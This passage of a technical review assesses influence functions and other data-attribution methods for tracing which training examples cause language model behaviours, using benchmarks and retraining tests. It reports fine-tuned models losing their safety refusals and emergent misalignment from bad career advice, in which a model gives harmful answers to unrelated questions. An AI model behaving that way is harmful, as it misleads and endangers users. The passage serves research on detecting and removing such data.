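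The result counts against the explanation it is meant to support. If incomplete convergence were the main problem, the scores should have improved as the model converged, but they didn't. The experiment also includes no case where the same scores work well on a converged language model, so it can't separate convergence from other possible causes. And the PBRF doesn't require convergence.

Incomplete convergence does make the formula worse at predicting the results of retraining, and here Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer a different diagnosis. They call leave-one-out "not broken, just noisy," because the initial weights and the order of the data vary randomly, so the same dataset yields a different model each time. They propose that attribution should predict how removing an example changes the distribution of possible models, not one particular model.

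Their evidence comes from a small network that predicts concrete strength from eight inputs. They removed single training examples, retrained, and compared the outputs with predictions. On individual runs the correlation was close to zero, because removing one example shifted the output far less than changing the random seed. When they averaged over hundreds of seeds, the correlation approached 0.9.

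The predictions in that test came from unrolled differentiation, not influence functions. Unrolled differentiation follows an example's effect through every training step. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, its result converges to the influence function plus a component in the flat directions. The proof allows many minima, so it doesn't need the convexity that the classical derivation requires, but training must still run long enough to approach a minimum. In their regression task, the correlation between the two methods reached about 0.9 late in training.

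This is a good answer to anyone who rejects influence functions for failing to match a single retraining run, but a weaker one to Li and colleagues, who judged the rankings by category labels. Their evaluation involved no retraining, so noise in retraining can't have lowered the results. Randomness could still matter by changing the influence scores themselves. *f-INE* (2025) reports that shuffling the training data is enough to make them vary considerably.

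The optimiser is another source of mismatch. Most language models train with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step using a running record of past gradients, while attribution methods that follow the training run usually assume plain gradient descent. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived a version for AdamW and checked it against retraining runs that skipped one example in one update. For Llama 3.2-1B fine-tuned on Alpaca, the rank correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. Correcting for the optimiser therefore improves the estimates but still leaves large errors when the learning rate is high.

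### Parameter change and behaviour change

Li and colleagues consider their third explanation the most fundamental. Influence functions work through changes in parameters, they argue, and such changes need not track changes in behaviour. To show this, they measured how far fine-tuning moved Llama2's parameters and how much it changed the share of harmful requests the model answered:

| Models compared | Change in attack success (points) | Distance between parameters |
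|---|---|---|
| Original and benign | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Original and harmful | 90.71 | 0.13 |
| Original and mixed | 90.24 | 0.11 |
| Benign and harmful | 90.47 | 0.18 |
| Benign and mixed | 90.00 | 0.16 |
| Harmful and mixed | 0.47 | 0.16 |

Benign and harmful training moved the model equally far, yet only harmful training broke its safety behaviour. Distance clearly doesn't predict behaviour here.

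But an influence score doesn't depend on distance alone. It multiplies the shift in parameters by the query's gradient, so direction matters as well:

$$\Delta L(q) \approx \nabla L(q)^\top \Delta\theta = \lVert\nabla L(q)\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert\cos\varphi$$

where φ is the angle between the two. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 1). A shift of (0.092, −0.092) has length 0.13 and leaves the query's loss unchanged to first order. A shift of (−0.092, −0.092) has the same length and lowers the loss by 0.18. Equal distances with very different effects are what the formula allows for.

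Judging by the table, the shifts may also have differed in direction. Two shifts of length 0.13 that end 0.18 apart are roughly at right angles, since 0.13 × √2 ≈ 0.18. By the same reasoning, the harmful and mixed shifts were also nearly at right angles, although those two models behaved almost identically. So similar behaviour can come from quite different parameters, but this doesn't refute the formula, because two shifts can differ in almost every direction and still have the same component along one query's gradient.

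Li and colleagues also found that the parameters kept moving after the training and validation losses had levelled off. This would happen if the parameters were moving in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Such movement has little effect on the influence score when the query's gradient has only a small component in those directions.

### Loss on one response

The more serious problem is the last step of the calculation, from parameters to the loss on one response, because that loss measures the probability of one exact text. A developer who asks why a model complied with a harmful request wants to understand the compliance, which could have been worded in thousands of ways. The first few words may determine whether the model complies, while most of the remaining loss depends on phrasing and subject matter. A training example that teaches the model vocabulary can therefore have a large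 effect on the loss but little effect on whether the model refuses.

The formula doesn't require this choice of target. As *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) sets out, influence functions can estimate the change in any differentiable function of the parameters. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, used this freedom to replace the query's loss with the strength of a concept inside the model. They represent a trait such as "evil" as a direction v in the activations of one layer, and ask how each training example affects the model's activation along it:

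$$I_v(z) = \nabla_\theta \langle v, a(x)\rangle^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here a(x) is the layer's activation on a test input x. As in the Anthropic study, they approximated the Hessian with EK-FAC.

For example, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. The ordinary influence scores pointed to groups of training texts about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while the concept scores pointed to criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

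Kowal and colleagues then tested the rankings by retraining on four datasets, each half benign and half misaligned, with the misaligned half containing material such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the model's "evil" score, as judged by another language model, and training on only those examples raised it. Concept scores worked better than ordinary influence scores on every dataset, but the ordinary scores also worked, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that the definition itself is flawed.

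Simpler methods sometimes did as well or better. One of them just measures how strongly a training example's activations point along the concept direction, with no gradients or Hessian. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, against about 1,160 for ordinary influence functions, not counting the time to fit the Hessian. On a real dataset of assistant conversations, it gave the best result of any method. Training on the 5 percent of data it ranked safest matched the full dataset's instruction-following score of 67 and cut the evil score from about 2.3 to 0.8. But it sometimes failed completely on a dataset of flawed maths solutions, whose content had little to do with the trait. The gradient-based methods did better on that dataset.

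Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, report results less favourable to influence functions. They studied abstention, a model's willingness to decline a question that has no reliable answer. Their target was the average log-likelihood of suitable responses to 300 such questions, so the outcome didn't depend on the wording of one response. They used EK-FAC to score the fine-tuning data of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. One example that ranked as helpful asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and its response declined to give one.

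They took 2.5 percent of the data from each end of the ranking and retrained the model after deleting those examples, doubling their weight, or rewriting their responses. They kept the order of the training data fixed, so reshuffling can't explain the differences. Influence scores are supposed to predict the effects of deleting and upweighting examples, but both changes had weak and inconsistent effects on abstention, sometimes in the wrong direction. Varying the weight didn't produce a consistent trend either. Rewriting the responses as abstentions reliably increased abstention, more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did.

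The same contrast appeared in tests of safety refusals in the 7-billion-parameter model. On one set of harmful prompts, the unmodified model scored 0.792, where higher means safer. Deleting either the supposedly helpful examples or the supposedly harmful ones gave 0.784. Rewriting the helpful group as refusals raised the score to 0.880, compared with 0.795 for random examples. Rewriting in the opposite direction lowered it to 0.334, but doing the same to random examples lowered it nearly as much, to 0.346.

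The rankings therefore identified examples related to the behaviour, and often good places to intervene, but didn't reliably predict the effect of reweighting those examples. Neither a short run of LiSSA nor a single badly chosen query can explain this. Two explanations remain possible. The scores may have mispredicted the change in log-likelihood, because deleting hundreds of examples is a much larger change than the formula assumes and the model may learn the same thing from other examples. Or the scores may have predicted that change correctly, but the log-likelihood didn't track abstention. The main results of Luo and colleagues measure abstention rather than log-likelihood, so they don't show which explanation is right. Only the second would confirm what Li and colleagues regard as the fundamental flaw.

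## What have later experiments shown?

A training example can belong to the same category as a query without having caused the response. A fine-tuning set might include a request for help with burglary that the model would have answered anyway, so training on it changed little. It might also include harmless examples that open with "Sure, here's how", which could make the model more likely to comply with any request. Li and colleagues scored methods by whether they picked out examples from the query's category. RepSim ranks examples by their similarity to the query, so this test may have favoured it. Later experiments either made similarity a less reliable guide to influence, or removed the top-ranked examples and retrained the model to see what changed.

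Methods based on representational similarity rank training examples differently from methods based on gradients. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. Scores agreed moderately among methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients or internal representations, but agreed little across kinds, to a degree that varied by task. RepSim is therefore a poor substitute for an influence score, but low agreement doesn't show which of the two is closer to the truth.

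### Harmful examples and their look-alikes

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) repeated the harmful-data task in *DATE-LM* with far more benign data. They hid 66 to 97 harmful examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations, using three harmful datasets in turn. In a second version, they added 66 to 121 safe refusals of harmful requests. These resemble the harmful examples because the requests are just as bad, but they teach the model to refuse. A method that identifies which examples cause harmful behavior should distinguish the two groups.

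The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. It equals 1 when every harmful example ranks above everything else, and a random ranking gets less than 0.01 here. The table gives averages over the three datasets. LESS is a gradient method that rescales gradients roughly as the Adam optimiser does and then compares their directions.

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B, benign data only | Llama-3.2-1B, refusals added | Llama3.1-8B, benign data only | Llama3.1-8B, refusals added |
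|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepSim | 0.759 | 0.597 | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.695 | 0.481 | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.686 | 0.510 | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 | not run | not run |
| DataInf | 0.552 | 0.304 | not run | not run |
| Gradient dot product | 0.550 | 0.302 | 0.371 | 0.234 |

The refusals lowered every method's score. RepSim lost the most on the 8-billion-parameter model, as expected of a method that measures similarity, but it still beat all the gradient methods. EK-FAC lost nearly half its score on the smaller model. This counts against influence functions, because a refusal and a harmful answer should push the model in opposite directions, and the sign of an influence score is supposed to capture that. The score of WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise harmful content, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. A classifier is probably the better choice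 for anyone who only wants to remove harmful text from a dataset.

The results behind these averages varied widely between datasets. Without refusals, EK-FAC scored a perfect 1.000 on JailbreakBench with Llama-3.2-1B, and RepSim scored 0.854. On ToxicChat, EK-FAC scored 0.264 and RepSim 0.632. So influence functions can find a few dozen harmful examples among 10,000, at least when those examples share a rigid format, as JailbreakBench's do.

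These results also depended on the choice of query. Jiao and colleagues used prompts paired with reference answers from the harmful datasets. When they instead used the unsafe responses written by Pythia-1b, another small model, EK-FAC's score fell from 1.000 to 0.007 on JailbreakBench and from 0.497 to 0.006 on a second dataset. Both lower scores are about what a random ranking would get. The other gradient methods' scores fell in the same way. This may be the most damaging result in the benchmark, because a developer investigating a harmful response normally has only that response to work from.

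Jiao and colleagues also removed the 30 examples that each of four methods ranked as most harmful, retrained the model, and measured how often it gave fully unsafe answers. They tested three models on three datasets, without the added refusals. LESS produced the lowest rate in all nine comparisons with RepSim, WildGuard and another detector, even though RepSim and WildGuard had been much better than LESS at finding harmful examples for the 8-billion-parameter model.

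The individual figures are noisy. On JailbreakBench, removing RepSim's top 30 examples raised the 8-billion-parameter model's unsafe rate from 60 to 74 percent, even though nearly all 30 must have been harmful. On ToxicChat, removing 30 examples selected with LESS gave a safer model than training on no harmful examples. Jiao and colleagues averaged over repeated responses, not repeated training runs, so chance could explain either result. Chance is a less likely explanation for nine wins in nine comparisons, so the method that was best at detecting harmful examples was apparently not the best at choosing which ones to remove.

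### Why long gradients distort the ranking

In the table, the methods that compare only the directions of gradients beat those that use a dot product, including the two with a curvature correction. A dot product multiplies the cosine of the angle between two gradients by both their lengths, which cosine similarity divides out. The query gradient's length is the same for every comparison, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but the training gradients vary in length. Against a query gradient of length 1, a training gradient with a length of 10 and a cosine of 0.1 scores 1.0, while one with a length of 1 and a cosine of 0.9 scores 0.9, even though it points almost the same way as the query. Texts that the model predicts badly tend to have long gradients, so with a dot product a few odd examples can rank near the top for many unrelated queries.

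LiSSA, DataInf and the dot product, as Li and colleagues used them, don't normalise for gradient length. Their low scores therefore don't show that the gradients lacked the relevant information, and Li and colleagues' own follow-up recovered many more harmful examples by normalising the gradients. But gradient cosine still scored below RepSim in all four columns of the table, so normalising doesn't overturn the 2024 comparison.

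Using cosine similarity also changes what the score means. The influence formula includes gradient length because training examples with longer gradients change the parameters more. A cosine score ignores length, so it may be better at finding related texts, but it no longer estimates how much the query's loss would change if one of them were missing from the training data.

### Tracing invented and altered facts

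In their factual task, Jiao and colleagues tried to prevent methods from finding the right training examples by simple word matching. They replaced the answer in half the training examples for each of 20 entities, for instance changing Italy to Canada, and fine-tuned models on the result. The queries were questions that a model now consistently answered with the replacement, and each method had to find the training examples that had taught the model that answer.

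On Pythia-1b, every gradient method found more of the right examples in its top 50 than RepSim did. LESS found 50.0 percent, EK-FAC 46.5 percent and RepSim 37.6 percent. On Llama-3.2-1B, only the two direction-based methods beat RepSim's 55.2 percent, while EK-FAC found 48.5 percent. On the 8-billion-parameter model, gradient cosine and RepSim nearly tied, at 62.6 and 62.5 percent.

The methods no longer tied when Jiao and colleagues removed each method's top ten examples per entity and retrained the 8-billion-parameter model. The retrained model still gave the altered answer to 20.2 percent of the queries when RepSim had chosen the examples, but to only 1.0 percent when gradient cosine had. On Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 28.3 percent for RepSim, 14.8 for EK-FAC and 10.2 for gradient cosine. On Pythia-1b, RepSim did slightly better than EK-FAC. Jiao and colleagues did not compare these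 results with removing random examples. This matters because they chose queries that got the altered answer every time, so some answers would probably have changed after any retraining.

An older benchmark of ordinary facts also shows that a method can be better at finding supporting examples but worse at finding examples that influence the model's answers. With Llama-3.2-1B, the keyword search method BM25 ranked 85.8 percent of the supporting examples in its top 50, while LESS ranked only 16.5 percent there. Yet removing LESS's top ten examples lowered the model's accuracy more, to 30.4 percent, compared with 35.7 percent after removing BM25's.

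Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, investigated why gradient methods miss supporting documents. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on facts that could not have appeared in its earlier training, such as an invented function that always returns the same value, and phrased the queries differently from the documents. EK-FAC found the right document about 70 percent of the time when each fact had only one, but found about 45 percent of the documents when each fact had 50. Most other gradient methods stayed below 35 percent throughout. RepSim also did badly in every setting, which suggests that its success in the 2024 paper depended on queries that looked like the training examples. BM25 did well because each invented function had a unique name.

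Part of the trouble came from the loss. Suppose the model assigns probability p to the next token. The usual loss is −log p, and its gradient equals

$$\nabla\left(-\log p\right) = (1-p)\,\nabla\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

The loss on the right, the negative log-odds, has a gradient in the same direction but without the factor 1 − p. When the model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, the gradient of the usual loss at that token is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. The words that state the fact then contribute almost nothing compared with the rest of the document. Yu and colleagues switched to log-odds and averaged only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. With both changes, the share of correct documents they found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

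They also ran a retraining test on the older benchmark of real facts, averaging over eight runs. Removing EK-FAC's top-ranked documents cut the model's accuracy by 30 percent with the usual loss and by 46 percent with both changes. For the dot product, the cuts were 7 and 23 percent. EK-FAC was the strongest gradient method even before the changes, so computing the curvature helped in this test.

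This is a plausible problem for the 2024 experiments too, since up to 25 passes over a small dataset can leave a model very confident about its training text. Yu and colleagues didn't rerun those experiments, though.

### Removing the source and training again

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked which training sentences a model had learned something from before testing whether influence functions could find them. For each of four grammatical patterns, they removed every sentence they could identify that contained it, then trained one model on the full data and another on what remained. They kept only the queries that the model trained on the full data got right and the other got wrong, because those were the queries where removing the sentences had changed the result.

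Each query was a pair of sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted a training sentence's influence on the wrong version from its influence on the right one, which cancels much of what the two versions share. They counted how many of the top ten sentences contained the pattern. They used K-FAC because EK-FAC's extra correction hardly changed the rankings in their tests. TrackStar estimates curvature from compressed gradients. All three methods used normalised gradients. The figures are percentages for the model trained on the most data.

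| Pattern | Queries | K-FAC | TrackStar | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 69 | 85.5 | 77.8 | 76.7 |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | 33 | 50.9 | 45.2 | 34.5 |
| Word order in questions | 191 | 50.4 | 15.4 | 37.1 |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 354 | 30.3 | 20.1 | 11.9 |

K-FAC was best on all four patterns. This fits the finding by Hong and colleagues that better curvature improves attribution, and suggests that curvature helps once gradient length no longer dominates. But the success rate varied greatly. BM25 found reflexives perfectly, as expected, because the two versions of the sentence differ only in the reflexive pronoun. It matched the best influence method on word order in questions and did worse on the other two patterns.

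A low score doesn't always mean the method failed. For reflexives, many of the other top sentences contained related evidence, like "the boy hurt his knee", which could also teach a model to match a pronoun to "boy". As in the 2024 harmful-data task, removing the whole group shows that the group mattered, but it doesn't show that each sentence in the group mattered more than every sentence outside it.

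Facts were harder, with at most 35 percent of the top ten sentences mentioning both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. On a model trained on Wikipedia, the best figure was 26 percent. With K-FAC on that model, 66 percent of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to normalisation, because it gives a single name more weight in a very short text. TrackStar did best on facts. BM25 did worse than the influence methods, but the subtraction put it at a disadvantage by cancelling the name that the two versions shared, and it improved substantially when scored on the correct sentence alone.

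The models were small, with at most 356 million parameters and 5.6 billion training tokens, and each training run was done only once. The subtraction also requires someone to write a wrong version of the response. Without the subtraction, the methods did about as well on facts and on two of the patterns, but not on reflexives or on words that need a negative.

### Ranking examples that are all harmful

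In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested attribution on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it harmful in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Because every example belonged to the harmful category, a category label couldn't rank them. Another language model, acting as judge, rated about 45 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers to unrelated questions as misaligned.

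They built their query from ten answers to each of 44 questions, weighting each answer's gradient by how aligned the judge found it, so that features common to good and bad answers would largely cancel. They scored the training examples with EK-FAC, removed a fifth of them, and retrained 12 times with different seeds and data orders.

Removing a random fifth hardly changed the misalignment rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40 percent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55. Under WildGuard's ranking, removing the most harmful fifth made no significant difference, and removing the least harmful fifth raised the rate only to about 47 percent. The influence scores were also informative in the middle of the ranking. Paulo and colleagues split the data into tenths and trained a model on each, and misalignment generally rose with predicted influence.

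They also trained on an even mix of good and bad career advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.9998, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. EK-FAC scored 0.9171. WildGuard would be the much better method by the 2024 paper's standard, which is how well a method sorts categories, but filtering with it changed the misalignment rate no more than filtering with EK-FAC did.

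This is the best evidence in favour of influence functions on a language model of this size, but it has limits. Removing the top fifth had an effect of only five percentage points. Gradient cosine did nearly as well as EK-FAC, so the compute-heavy curvature calculation added little. The main comparison was with a harmfulness classifier, not with RepSim.

The result also differs from that of Luo and colleagues, who found that deleting highly ranked examples had weak and inconsistent effects. Paulo and colleagues deleted a share of the data eight times as large, averaged over many training runs, and built their query from judged behaviour. Any of these could explain the difference.

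The scores depended partly on which model produced them. Rankings from different seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, but rankings from different models sometimes correlated negatively. Filtering OLMo's data generally worked best with OLMo's own scores. This pattern would be unlikely if the method merely recognised bad advice.

### How well do the scores predict retraining?

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction directly in *Bergson*, a paper on an open-source attribution library. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on text from Wikipedia, then retrained it 400 times on different subsets of the data. For each of 50 queries, they added up the scores of the examples in each subset and compared the subsets' ranking by total score with their ranking by actual effect. The rank correlation was 0.257 for EK-FAC and 0.184 for TrackStar.

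Both scores are above zero but weak. MAGIC reached 0.983 on the same test, so random variation in retraining can't be the main reason they are weak. MAGIC is an exact form of unrolled differentiation, so it doesn't need to assume that training converged or to approximate the Hessian. SOURCE, which approximates the unrolling with a few checkpoints, reached 0.387.

The effect of training data on this model was highly predictable, and influence functions captured only a small part of it. But MAGIC needs the whole training run, and developers of open models often release only the final weights. For those models, MAGIC can trace what a model learns from a user's own fine-tuning, but not from pretraining.
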